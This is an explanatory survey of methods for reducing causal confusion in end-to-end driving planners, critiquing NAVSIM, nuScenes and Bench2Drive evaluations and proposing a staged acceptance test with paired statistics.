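A rule-based procedure produces the nominal path without using the expert's driving. It finds the car's lane on the map, follows connected lanes that fit the navigation command, and joins the car's current position to the lane centre with a smooth curve. It then sets a speed profile from the car's current speed, the speed limit, traffic rules and the sharpness of the bends. The resulting path consists of eight positions over four seconds.

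One part of the network learns to predict a nominal path from the map features, the command and the ego status. Another part learns the correction, which is the expert's path minus the predicted nominal path. This second part uses diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a plausible sample, so it can propose several corrections for the same scene, such as following or overtaking. A ranking network then chooses among the resulting paths.

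Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a stationary car. The nominal path covers 40 metres in four seconds. If the expert stops after 15 metres, the correction for the last position is −25 metres. On an empty road, the expert roughly follows the nominal path and the correction is close to zero. The correction network therefore has little to learn about routine driving and mainly learns how to respond to traffic.

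What the driver would do without traffic is a causal question, but *CausalDrive* answers it with rules and a stated modelling assumption instead of estimating the answer from data. The nominal path also starts at the car's current speed, which earlier traffic may have influenced. For a car crawling in a queue, the calculation removes the other cars but keeps the low speed they caused.

Because the correction network receives the map, the traffic, the ego status and the nominal path, it could still learn to swerve whenever it detects cones. A developer could test for this by removing all the traffic from a scene. By the method's definition, the correction should then be close to zero.

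*CausalDrive* measures planning quality on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans on recorded scenes where other road users do not react. The table shows how each part affected the score.

| Planner | NAVSIM v1 score | Time-to-collision score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, the starting planner | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Nominal path only | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Nominal path and correction | 89.9 | 95.7 |
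| The same with ranking | 91.2 | 95.9 |

The nominal path alone does badly because it ignores traffic. Splitting the target raised the overall score by 1.8 points, and the ranking network, which is trained to predict the benchmark score, added another 1.3. The final score matches DiffusionDriveV2's, which refines whole paths with reinforcement learning.

CausalDrive's advantage was larger in scenes where the expert departed furthest from the nominal path, such as dense traffic and turns across oncoming cars. On NAVSIM v2, it scored 82.3 to DiffusionDriveV2's 72.4 in these scenes, and 89.5 to 87.5 across all scenes. Because CausalDrive's own nominal path defined these scenes, the selection may favour it. The results suggest that the split helps a planner learn responses to traffic, but they do not show which inputs trigger those responses.

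### Replacing the expert's path

The expert's path is also the starting point for Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, a NeurIPS paper that blames causal confusion on noise in the recorded driving. A driver may drift slightly to one side out of habit or carelessness, and nothing in the scene explains it. Huang and colleagues therefore take most of the training signal from the planner's own perception of lanes and other road users. They add three losses to a planner similar to VAD:

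- **Lane choice.** The planner picks the left, current or right lane. The correct answer is the lane whose centre is closest to the end of the expert's path.
- **Lane centre.** Each point on the expert's path moves to the nearest point on the chosen lane's centre line, if one is close enough. The planner learns to follow the altered path.
- **Collision.** If the planned path overlaps another road user's predicted position, the loss pushes the two apart. It equals max(0, β − d), where d is the distance between them and β is the distance at which the penalty ends.

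These losses are not derived from a causal graph or adjustment formula. The diagnosis is also incomplete, because deviations unrelated to the scene tend to average out with enough recordings. Deviations cause lasting errors when they are correlated with the inputs, as in the earlier example of a gust that moved both the car and the steering wheel.

Moving points to the lane centre can also erase a proper response, such as an expert shifting half a metre to give a cyclist more room. The altered path still shows how far along the road the expert had travelled at each moment, so it keeps the expert's speed. A planner could still learn to copy previous braking from it.

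Even so, the closed-loop gains were large. The Bench2Drive score was 78.08, compared with 42.35 for VAD, and the success rate was 48.64%, compared with 15.00%. But the comfort score fell from 46.01 to 12.37. The next table shows how the losses affected the average success rate in merging and overtaking.

| Training | Open-loop path error (m) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 | 14.89% |
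| With lane centre | 0.78 | 25.35% |
| With lane centre and lane choice | 0.75 | 34.10% |
| With all three losses | 0.77 | 54.17% |
| With the collision loss only | 0.90 | 15.84% |
| All three losses, no imitation loss | 2.89 | 33.40% |

In the last row, without an imitation loss, the planner's path error more than tripled, yet it succeeded more than twice as often as the planner trained only to imitate. The expert still determined the correct lane and supplied points where no lane centre was nearby. The collision loss achieved little alone but added 20 percentage points when combined with the other two losses. Huang and colleagues suggest that without lane information, the planner became too cautious around stationary obstacles.

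### Predicting the car and its neighbours together

*Causality-Aware End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Ego-Centric Joint Scene Modeling* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal" to mean that road users influence one another. Many planners predict each road user's path separately, so they might plan a merge while predicting that the neighbouring car will never make room. The paper's planner, CaAD, learns several possible futures, each with a path for the self-driving car and matching paths for its neighbours.

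During training, CaAD selects the version in which the car's own path is closest to the recorded one. It then trains the paths of other road users in that version, but only those whose predicted movements could cross the car's route. The rest keep their separate forecasts.

This makes the predictions consistent but does not establish who influenced whom. Suppose neighbouring drivers leave a gap in 30% of cases, and the expert merges only when they do. Every merge in the recordings then occurs with a gap, so P(gap | merge) is 100%. If a planner merged regardless, P(gap | do(merge)) would be close to 30%, plus any cases in which drivers braked to avoid a crash. A planner that treated the 100% as the effect of merging would predict that drivers always make room.

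A second training stage may reduce this risk. CaAD samples several paths for the car, scores them with a penalty for any collision, and makes the better ones more likely. The scoring uses the recorded movements of other road users, so it can penalise a merge into a gap that was not there, but CaAD cannot learn from it how those road users would have reacted to a different move.

Moon and colleagues tested joint prediction and the reward stage, separately and together, on a small subset of Bench2Drive. The baseline succeeded on 62.96% of routes, compared with 64.81% with the reward stage alone, 75.93% with joint prediction alone, and 79.63% with both. These percentages match a subset of 54 routes, on which the four versions would have completed 34, 35, 41 and 43. Joint prediction made a noticeable difference, but the reward stage added only one or two routes.

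On the full benchmark, CaAD improved slightly on HiP-AD, the planner it builds on. The table compares this gain with those of the other methods tested on Bench2Drive.

| Method | Compared with | Driving score | Success rate | Causal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CausalVAD* | VAD-tiny | 42.73 → 49.83 | 14.18% → 19.42% | Backdoor, approximated |
| Huang and colleagues | VAD | 42.35 → 78.08 | 15.00% → 48.64% | None |
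| Du and colleagues | TransFuser++ | 84.21 → 86.86 | 67.27% → 68.63% | Front-door, by analogy |
| Moon and colleagues | HiP-AD | 86.77 → 87.53 | 69.09% → 71.81% | None |

The method with the largest gain used new training targets and no causal formula. The comparison is rough, because the planners had different training data and those that started out weaker had more room to improve. But how closely a method follows causal theory is evidently a poor guide to how much it will improve driving.

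### Training on written causes

Another way to add causal assumptions is to train the planner on written reasons for the expert's actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model trained on the Chain of Causation dataset. Each of its texts links something visible in the scene to a specific driving decision. People and automatic labelling tools produced the texts together.

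The dataset is meant to avoid three faults of earlier ones. Some explanations in those datasets recommend general caution without naming a decision, and others cite irrelevant conditions such as sunny weather. The third fault arises when the labeller sees the whole video. The labeller might then write that the driver slowed for a pedestrian who stepped out only after the braking had begun. A model trained on such labels would learn to give reasons it could not have observed.

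Good labels can supply information that recorded paths lack. If a pedestrian and a brake light always appear together, for example, the label "the driver braked for the pedestrian" indicates which one mattered. But the labels are judgements about what probably caused an action. No intervention confirms them, and the method uses no adjustment formula.

Alpamayo-R1 processes the camera images and the car's past motion, writes a reason for its driving decision, and then produces a path. Each step can use everything before it, so the images and past motion can influence the path without going through the reason. The reason is therefore an incomplete mediator, like the cluster centres in DeLL. The model might write that the car is stopping for a red light while the path depends on the car's earlier braking.

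NVIDIA's researchers used reinforcement learning to train a planner that gives reasons for its path, rewarding both good reasons and agreement between reason and path. The training improved the quality of the reasons by 45%, as judged by another large model, and their consistency with the path by 37%. But consistency does not show that the reason produced the path, since both can come from the same shortcut. For example, a planner that swerves at every cone could write "cones block the lane" each time and be consistent, even when the lane is clear.

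Alpamayo-R1's planning was up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than that of a version that predicts only paths. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Learning to write reasons may have improved the features the model uses for planning, even if the path depends little on the text it writes in a given scene.

In Alpamayo-1.5, a model in the same series, the path seems to depend little on the model's written reasons. As described earlier, Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of those reasons affected the path much less than blanking the camera input did.

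A planner can also act safely but give a false reason. *CausalVAD* reports that Senna, a language-based planner, manoeuvred safely when another vehicle cut in, but attributed the manoeuvre to a nonexistent problem with low clearance under an overpass. An auditor who read only this explanation would have looked for a fault in how Senna estimates clearance, and would not have learned whether it had responded to the other vehicle.

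## Testing whether the policy generalises to new traffic

Developers who say that a policy now relies on causal features usually cite a benchmark score. The score supports that claim only if a policy that ignored those features would score clearly lower. Researchers have checked this by running deliberately handicapped planners on the benchmarks, and some scored nearly as well as the best planners.

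### Ego status on nuScenes

In 2023, most developers of end-to-end planners tested them on the nuScenes recordings. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, AD-MLP, that received no view of the road. Its 21 input numbers gave the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and the navigation command. Its average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, which used cameras. VAD had the lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but on 4,819 test samples that is a difference of only two or three samples.

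AD-MLP's input included a command based on the human driver's future movement. As is common practice, the command was "left" or "right" if the driver moved more than 2 metres to that side within the next three seconds. Adding this command reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

Li and colleagues removed the past positions because a human driver had produced them, and their network still achieved a path error of 0.35 metres. When they then gave VAD blank camera images, it could no longer detect anything, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving its speed reading raised the error to 3.19 metres.

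Averages on nuScenes are also a poor measure of performance in turns, because most of the driving is straight. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera planner to recognise the road map, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight sections, so the overall rate got worse.

They also measured how often a planned path hit the kerb. This revealed a weakness in the network without cameras, which scored 2.93% against 1.59% for UniAD. But VAD with its speed reading set to zero scored 1.23%, better than either, because its planned path kept the car where it was.

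Closed-loop tests were much harder on AD-MLP. It completed 1% of runs in *DriveE2E* and none of the routes in Bench2Drive.

### Driving from memory on NAVSIM

The designers of NAVSIM tried to close this loophole. They removed scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed, and they replaced the distance to the human path with a short simulation. The planner sees one recorded moment and plans four seconds of driving. The simulator then moves the car along that plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. In version 1, each scene's score is

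NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area, so a car that leaves the road scores zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A simple network that receives only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, which suggests that a high score requires a view of the scene.

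Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested whether that view has to be current. They started from DrivoR, a planner that condenses its camera images into 64 vectors, proposes 64 paths and picks the one it rates highest. They changed it as follows:

1. They ran DrivoR's vision network on the training drives and stored the vectors for each frame, together with the car's position and heading.
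2. In each test scene, they withheld the camera images and retrieved up to ten stored frames from within 20 metres, each from a different earlier drive.
3. A small network compressed each stored frame to eight vectors and added where it had been recorded relative to the car.
4. They retrained the planner to use these memories and the current ego status.

Most of the memories came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They could show a crossing, the lane layout or a street that is usually crowded, but not whether anyone was on the crossing or the light was red during the test scene.

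| Planner's input on NAVSIM v1 | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status only | 96.1 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Ego status and a detailed map | 97.9 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| Ego status and memories | 98.3 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Ego status and current cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 93.7 |

The planner without a current view lost only 2.6 points. About 1.6 of them came from a four-point drop in progress, which has a weight of 5/12 before the other factors apply. Löwens and colleagues found that the planner drove more cautiously, especially where traffic is often dense, and a slower car meets fewer road users in four seconds. Ego status also helped, because in most of the cases they examined where the planner stopped at a red light or crossing, the human driver had already begun to brake. The planner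 only had to continue braking and could use the memory to find where to stop.

The result did not depend on many memories or perfect positions. The planner scored 89.8 points with one memory per scene, and still scored 86.9 with position errors typical of consumer equipment.

The planner scored 45.0 with memories and 46.7 with cameras on navhard, a set of harder scenes from NAVSIM version 2. These scores are not comparable with the 89.5 that *CausalDrive* reports for version 2, because that figure comes from a different set of scenes, navtest.

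### The same planner in closed loop

On Bench2Drive, memory was a much poorer substitute for cameras. The planner completed 30.5% of the 220 routes with cameras, 9.5% with memories and 2.4% with ego status alone. Each route starts from a standstill, so the ego status does not reflect a human driver's braking. The routes also last far longer than four seconds, and the gap in collisions widened with distance.

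The losses were large where the car had to respond to something present at that moment. With memories, it completed 1 of 30 routes involving pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 11 with cameras. On routes with cut-ins, hard braking and sudden obstacles, it completed 7 of 25 with memories and 17 with cameras. With memories, it still completed all five routes on which a car joins a motorway ahead, because slowing down before the slip road every time is enough to complete them.

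Two details qualify the comparison. Löwens and colleagues had to adapt DrivoR to Bench2Drive themselves, and it did far worse than the leading planners even with cameras. The version with memories tended to stand still until the researchers made it choose the path with the most progress, which raised its driving score from 26.6 to 34.7.

A further test used RealEngine, a simulator built from real recordings. RealEngine uses 14 NAVSIM scenes, and its safety tests insert vehicles that were not in the original recordings.

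| RealEngine test | Cameras | Memories | Ego status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| Closed loop, recorded traffic | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| Closed loop, inserted vehicles | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Closed loop, two copies of the planner | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |

In open-loop tests, the planner with memories matched the one with cameras. In safety tests with inserted vehicles, it scored about half as much as the planner with cameras and did worse than the planner with ego status alone, perhaps because its memories of a clear road made it drive less cautiously. There are only 21 of these safety tests, so the exact scores are uncertain.

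A closed-loop test is not necessarily demanding. In HUGSIM's nuScenes scenarios, the planner scored only 4.2 points lower with memories (32.2) than with cameras (36.4), even though runs lasted up to 56 seconds. The 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes.

### Training without the test locations

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive use largely the same places for training and testing, so a planner with cameras could have memorised the streets. To check this, Löwens and colleagues retrained the camera planner without data from some locations, then tested it only in those locations.

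| Test locations | Score when trained on all places | Score when trained without these places |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh (NAVSIM v2 score) | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Two CARLA towns (Bench2Drive success rate) | 24.1% | 27.7% |

Neither result got worse, so the tests gave no sign that the planner had memorised places. The CARLA evidence is weak because the percentages correspond to 13 and 15 of 54 routes, and a test that small could miss a moderate drop in performance.

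A planner can also pass this test while ignoring traffic. In a new city, its cameras show the lanes and crossings directly, and these may be enough for a high NAVSIM score.

### What a NAVSIM score can establish

*CausalDrive*, which separates a path without traffic from a correction for traffic, scored 91.2 on the same NAVSIM v1 test, compared with 91.1 for the planner with memories. Both had progress scores of 86.0, and their collision scores were 98.4 and 98.3 respectively. A planner can therefore reach this score without seeing the traffic it should respond to, so the score doesn't show that CausalDrive has learned what causes an expert to brake.

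Löwens and colleagues did not test CausalDrive, so we cannot conclude that it fails. It may respond to traffic very well. Inserting a vehicle into its path, or replacing its sensor data with stored data, would help to show whether it does.

NAVSIM scores give some indication of how well a planner drives in closed loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between their NAVSIM v1 scores and their Bench2Drive driving scores. Across seven planners, the correlation between path error and the Bench2Drive score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance.

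All eight planners used current sensor data. Adding the planner with memories as a ninth lowers the correlation to 0.65. Researchers built that planner to expose the benchmark's weaknesses, so it is not a typical entry. But a developer testing a planner for shortcuts cannot assume that the planner being tested is typical.

Planners that handle turns well in NAVSIM can still fail many turns in closed loop. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues evaluated four released planners whose NAVSIM v2 scores on navtest were between 88.6 and 91.7. On NAVSIM's own turns, 86–95% of their plans succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same planners passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the planner and simulator. NAVSIM starts every test at or near the human driver's path, so a planner never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

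### Faults in Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is more demanding, but in October 2026 Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reported faults that can distort its results. One fault is in the controller that turns a planned path into steering. The controller calculates one steering angle from the planner's path and another towards a target point on the route. It often uses the second, and in some scenarios it overrode the planner this way in more than half of all frames.

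The researchers switched this off on ten of the routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A rule that used no sensor data, drove at 5 metres per second and steered towards the target point scored 48.57 with the original controller. Much of UniAD's steering had evidently come from the benchmark.

The target points were also wrong. In the training data, they were typically about 5 metres ahead of the car, but during evaluation the median distance was 65 metres for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD. Correcting this mismatch, with the steering override still off, raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32.

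The override can affect only planners that pass their path to the default controller. Only UniAD and VAD did so among the eight planners examined by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues. They did not check whether the other six had a mismatch in target points.

The comfort score had separate faults. It used the wrong sampling rate and mixed up degrees and radians, so almost any movement counted as uncomfortable. It also awarded points for each second of smooth motion, including time spent standing still. Across eight planners, its correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97, compared with 0.06 for a corrected score based on distance. Huang and colleagues' training targets may therefore have seemed to reduce comfort partly because their car spent less time stuck.

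### How large a gain has to be

A success rate from 220 routes also has a sampling error. If p is the success rate and n the number of routes, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a success rate of 30.5%, the standard error is √(0.305 × 0.695/220), or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or ±6 points, so the result is compatible with a true rate between about 24% and 37%.

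When two planners' scores have separate errors, the margin of error for the difference between them is wider than for either score alone. The table uses this wider margin for several gains on Bench2Drive, most of them from the planners with built-in causal assumptions.

| Comparison | Gain in success rate (points) | Margin if the routes were separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, against VAD | 33.6 | ±8.1 |
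| Löwens and colleagues, cameras against memories | 21.0 | ±7.2 |
| *CausalVAD*, against VAD-tiny | 5.2 | ±7.0 |
| Löwens and colleagues, cameras and memories against cameras | 3.1 | ±8.7 |
| Moon and colleagues, against HiP-AD | 2.7 | ±8.5 |
| Du and colleagues, against TransFuser++ | 1.4 | ±8.7 |

The two large gains are clearly more than sampling error. The four small ones could be chance on this calculation, but the calculation overstates the uncertainty because both planners in each pair drove the same routes. Some routes are harder than others for both planners, and a paired test removes that shared variation.

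A paired test counts only the routes on which the two planners had different results. If neither planner is better, each of those routes is equally likely to favour either one. The 3.1-point gain in the table is a net gain of 7 routes, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many routes changed in each direction. The splits below are invented.

| Routes only the new planner completed | Routes only the old planner completed | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
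|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3 | 9% |
| 27 | 20 | 38% |

Developers should therefore publish the result for every route. With only the two totals, a reader cannot carry out this test.

Even a convincing paired result applies only to the two trained networks compared, and retraining with another random seed may reverse it. *MOVER* (2026), for example, compares a planner that learns how much weight to give different summaries of the scene with a version that weights them equally. It trains both versions with three seeds and drives all 220 routes with each trained network.

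The learned weights gave a higher driving score with every seed, by an average of 0.60 points. But with only three pairs, the 95% interval ran from −0.47 to 1.67, so *MOVER* reports the gain as not statistically significant.

Testing many variants also risks false positives, since one in twenty useless changes will pass a 5% test by luck. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compares policies on episodes with the same routes and random seeds, and applies the Holm correction. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.5% to count as significant, the next below 0.56%, and so on.

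### Preparing an acceptance test

The tests below are ordered by the effort they take, from checks of single plans to actual driving. Before starting, the tester should set the pass marks and choose two policies for comparison: the policy before the remedy, and one that has had the same amount of extra training without the remedy.

Gao and colleagues show why a fine-tuned policy should be compared with a control trained for the same length of time. One of their fine-tuned policies passed 8.2 percentage points more turns in the Odyssey simulator than the policies it started from. A control trained equally long without new data gained 5.0 points, and they attribute most of the improvement to the extra training.

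### Step 1: Remove irrelevant objects

The tester deletes objects that cannot affect the car, such as a vehicle parked behind a barrier, and measures how much the plan changes. People or a simulator should decide which objects are irrelevant, for the reasons given in the discussion of audits. For camera images, the tester also edits empty patches of the same size to measure how much the editing itself changes the plan.

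If deleting irrelevant objects changes the plan clearly more often than editing empty patches does, that counts against the policy. Passing this test is weak evidence on its own. The planner that drove from memory would pass perfectly because it could not detect any of the objects.

### Step 2: Insert relevant objects

Next, the tester places a pedestrian or vehicle in the car's path, and in a matching scene places the same object safely to one side. If the car replays the original drive, it should hit the object in its path, which confirms that the car must respond to it. A reference driver with full knowledge of the scene should be able to avoid the object. In HUGSIM, a replay of the recorded human drives scores 0.88 without inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them, so the car must respond to those vehicles.

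The policy fails if it keeps to its plan when the reference driver would brake or steer away. Responding just as strongly to the object at the side is also a bad sign, because the policy may have learned to brake for pedestrians anywhere in view. Even with no failures in 60 independent scenes, a policy could still have a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

### Step 3: Break the suspected correlation

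To separate the suspected shortcut from the real cause, the tester then needs to test the policy with both present, with each one alone, and with neither. The invented results below are for a policy that may be braking for cones instead of the blocked lane behind them.

| | Cones present | Cones absent |
|---|---|---|
| Lane blocked | Brakes in 98% of runs | Brakes in 60% |
| Lane clear | Brakes in 45% | Brakes in 2% |

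If the recordings contain only blocked lanes with cones and clear lanes without cones, this policy appears correct 98% of the time. In the full table, adding cones raises braking by 38 percentage points when the lane is blocked and by 43 when it is clear. Either increase is evidence against the policy if it is larger than the sampling error, unless the expert also slows down for cones alone.

Testing whether a policy copies its past actions requires letting the policy drive. To test for inertia, the tester starts the car at rest in front of a green light with a clear road. A policy that doesn't move may be using the car's zero speed as a cue to stay stopped.

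### Step 4: Hold out places

The developer retrains the policy without any drives from the test locations and removes those locations from any stored map or memory. The developer then compares it with the same design trained on an equally large set that includes those locations. Löwens and colleagues' restricted planners had about 20% less data, so a fall in their scores could have come from either the smaller training set or the unfamiliar locations.

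A drop in performance at the held-out locations that exceeds the paired margin is evidence against the policy. The test should also hold out kinds of traffic, such as a type of junction or a manoeuvre by another driver, because a new street with familiar traffic tests only part of the claim that the policy generalises. If possible, the tester should use a simulator that the developers did not use to choose the policy.

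### Step 5: Drive long closed-loop routes

Finally, the policy drives long routes among road users that react to it. The tester switches off any steering override and supplies target points like those in training. Both comparison policies drive the same routes with the same random seeds. Each design is trained several times.

Route length matters because small failure rates accumulate. A policy that gets through 98% of 150-metre stretches would complete only about 77% of 2-kilometre routes, even if failures on different stretches were independent. If it completes far fewer, its own mistakes are probably taking it into situations it cannot handle.

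Each difficult manoeuvre also needs to be tested from several slightly different starts. Gao and colleagues drove turns from eight starts each, and for most planners, 23–41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. Evaluations should report results for each manoeuvre alongside the total score. Two planners in the same study both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM, but one passed 51% of the turns and the other 68%.

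At this stage, the claim fails if the policy does no better than the equally trained control in the paired test. It also fails if the policy has fewer collisions but more standstills, since a car that has learned to wait can avoid most collisions without recognising any hazards.
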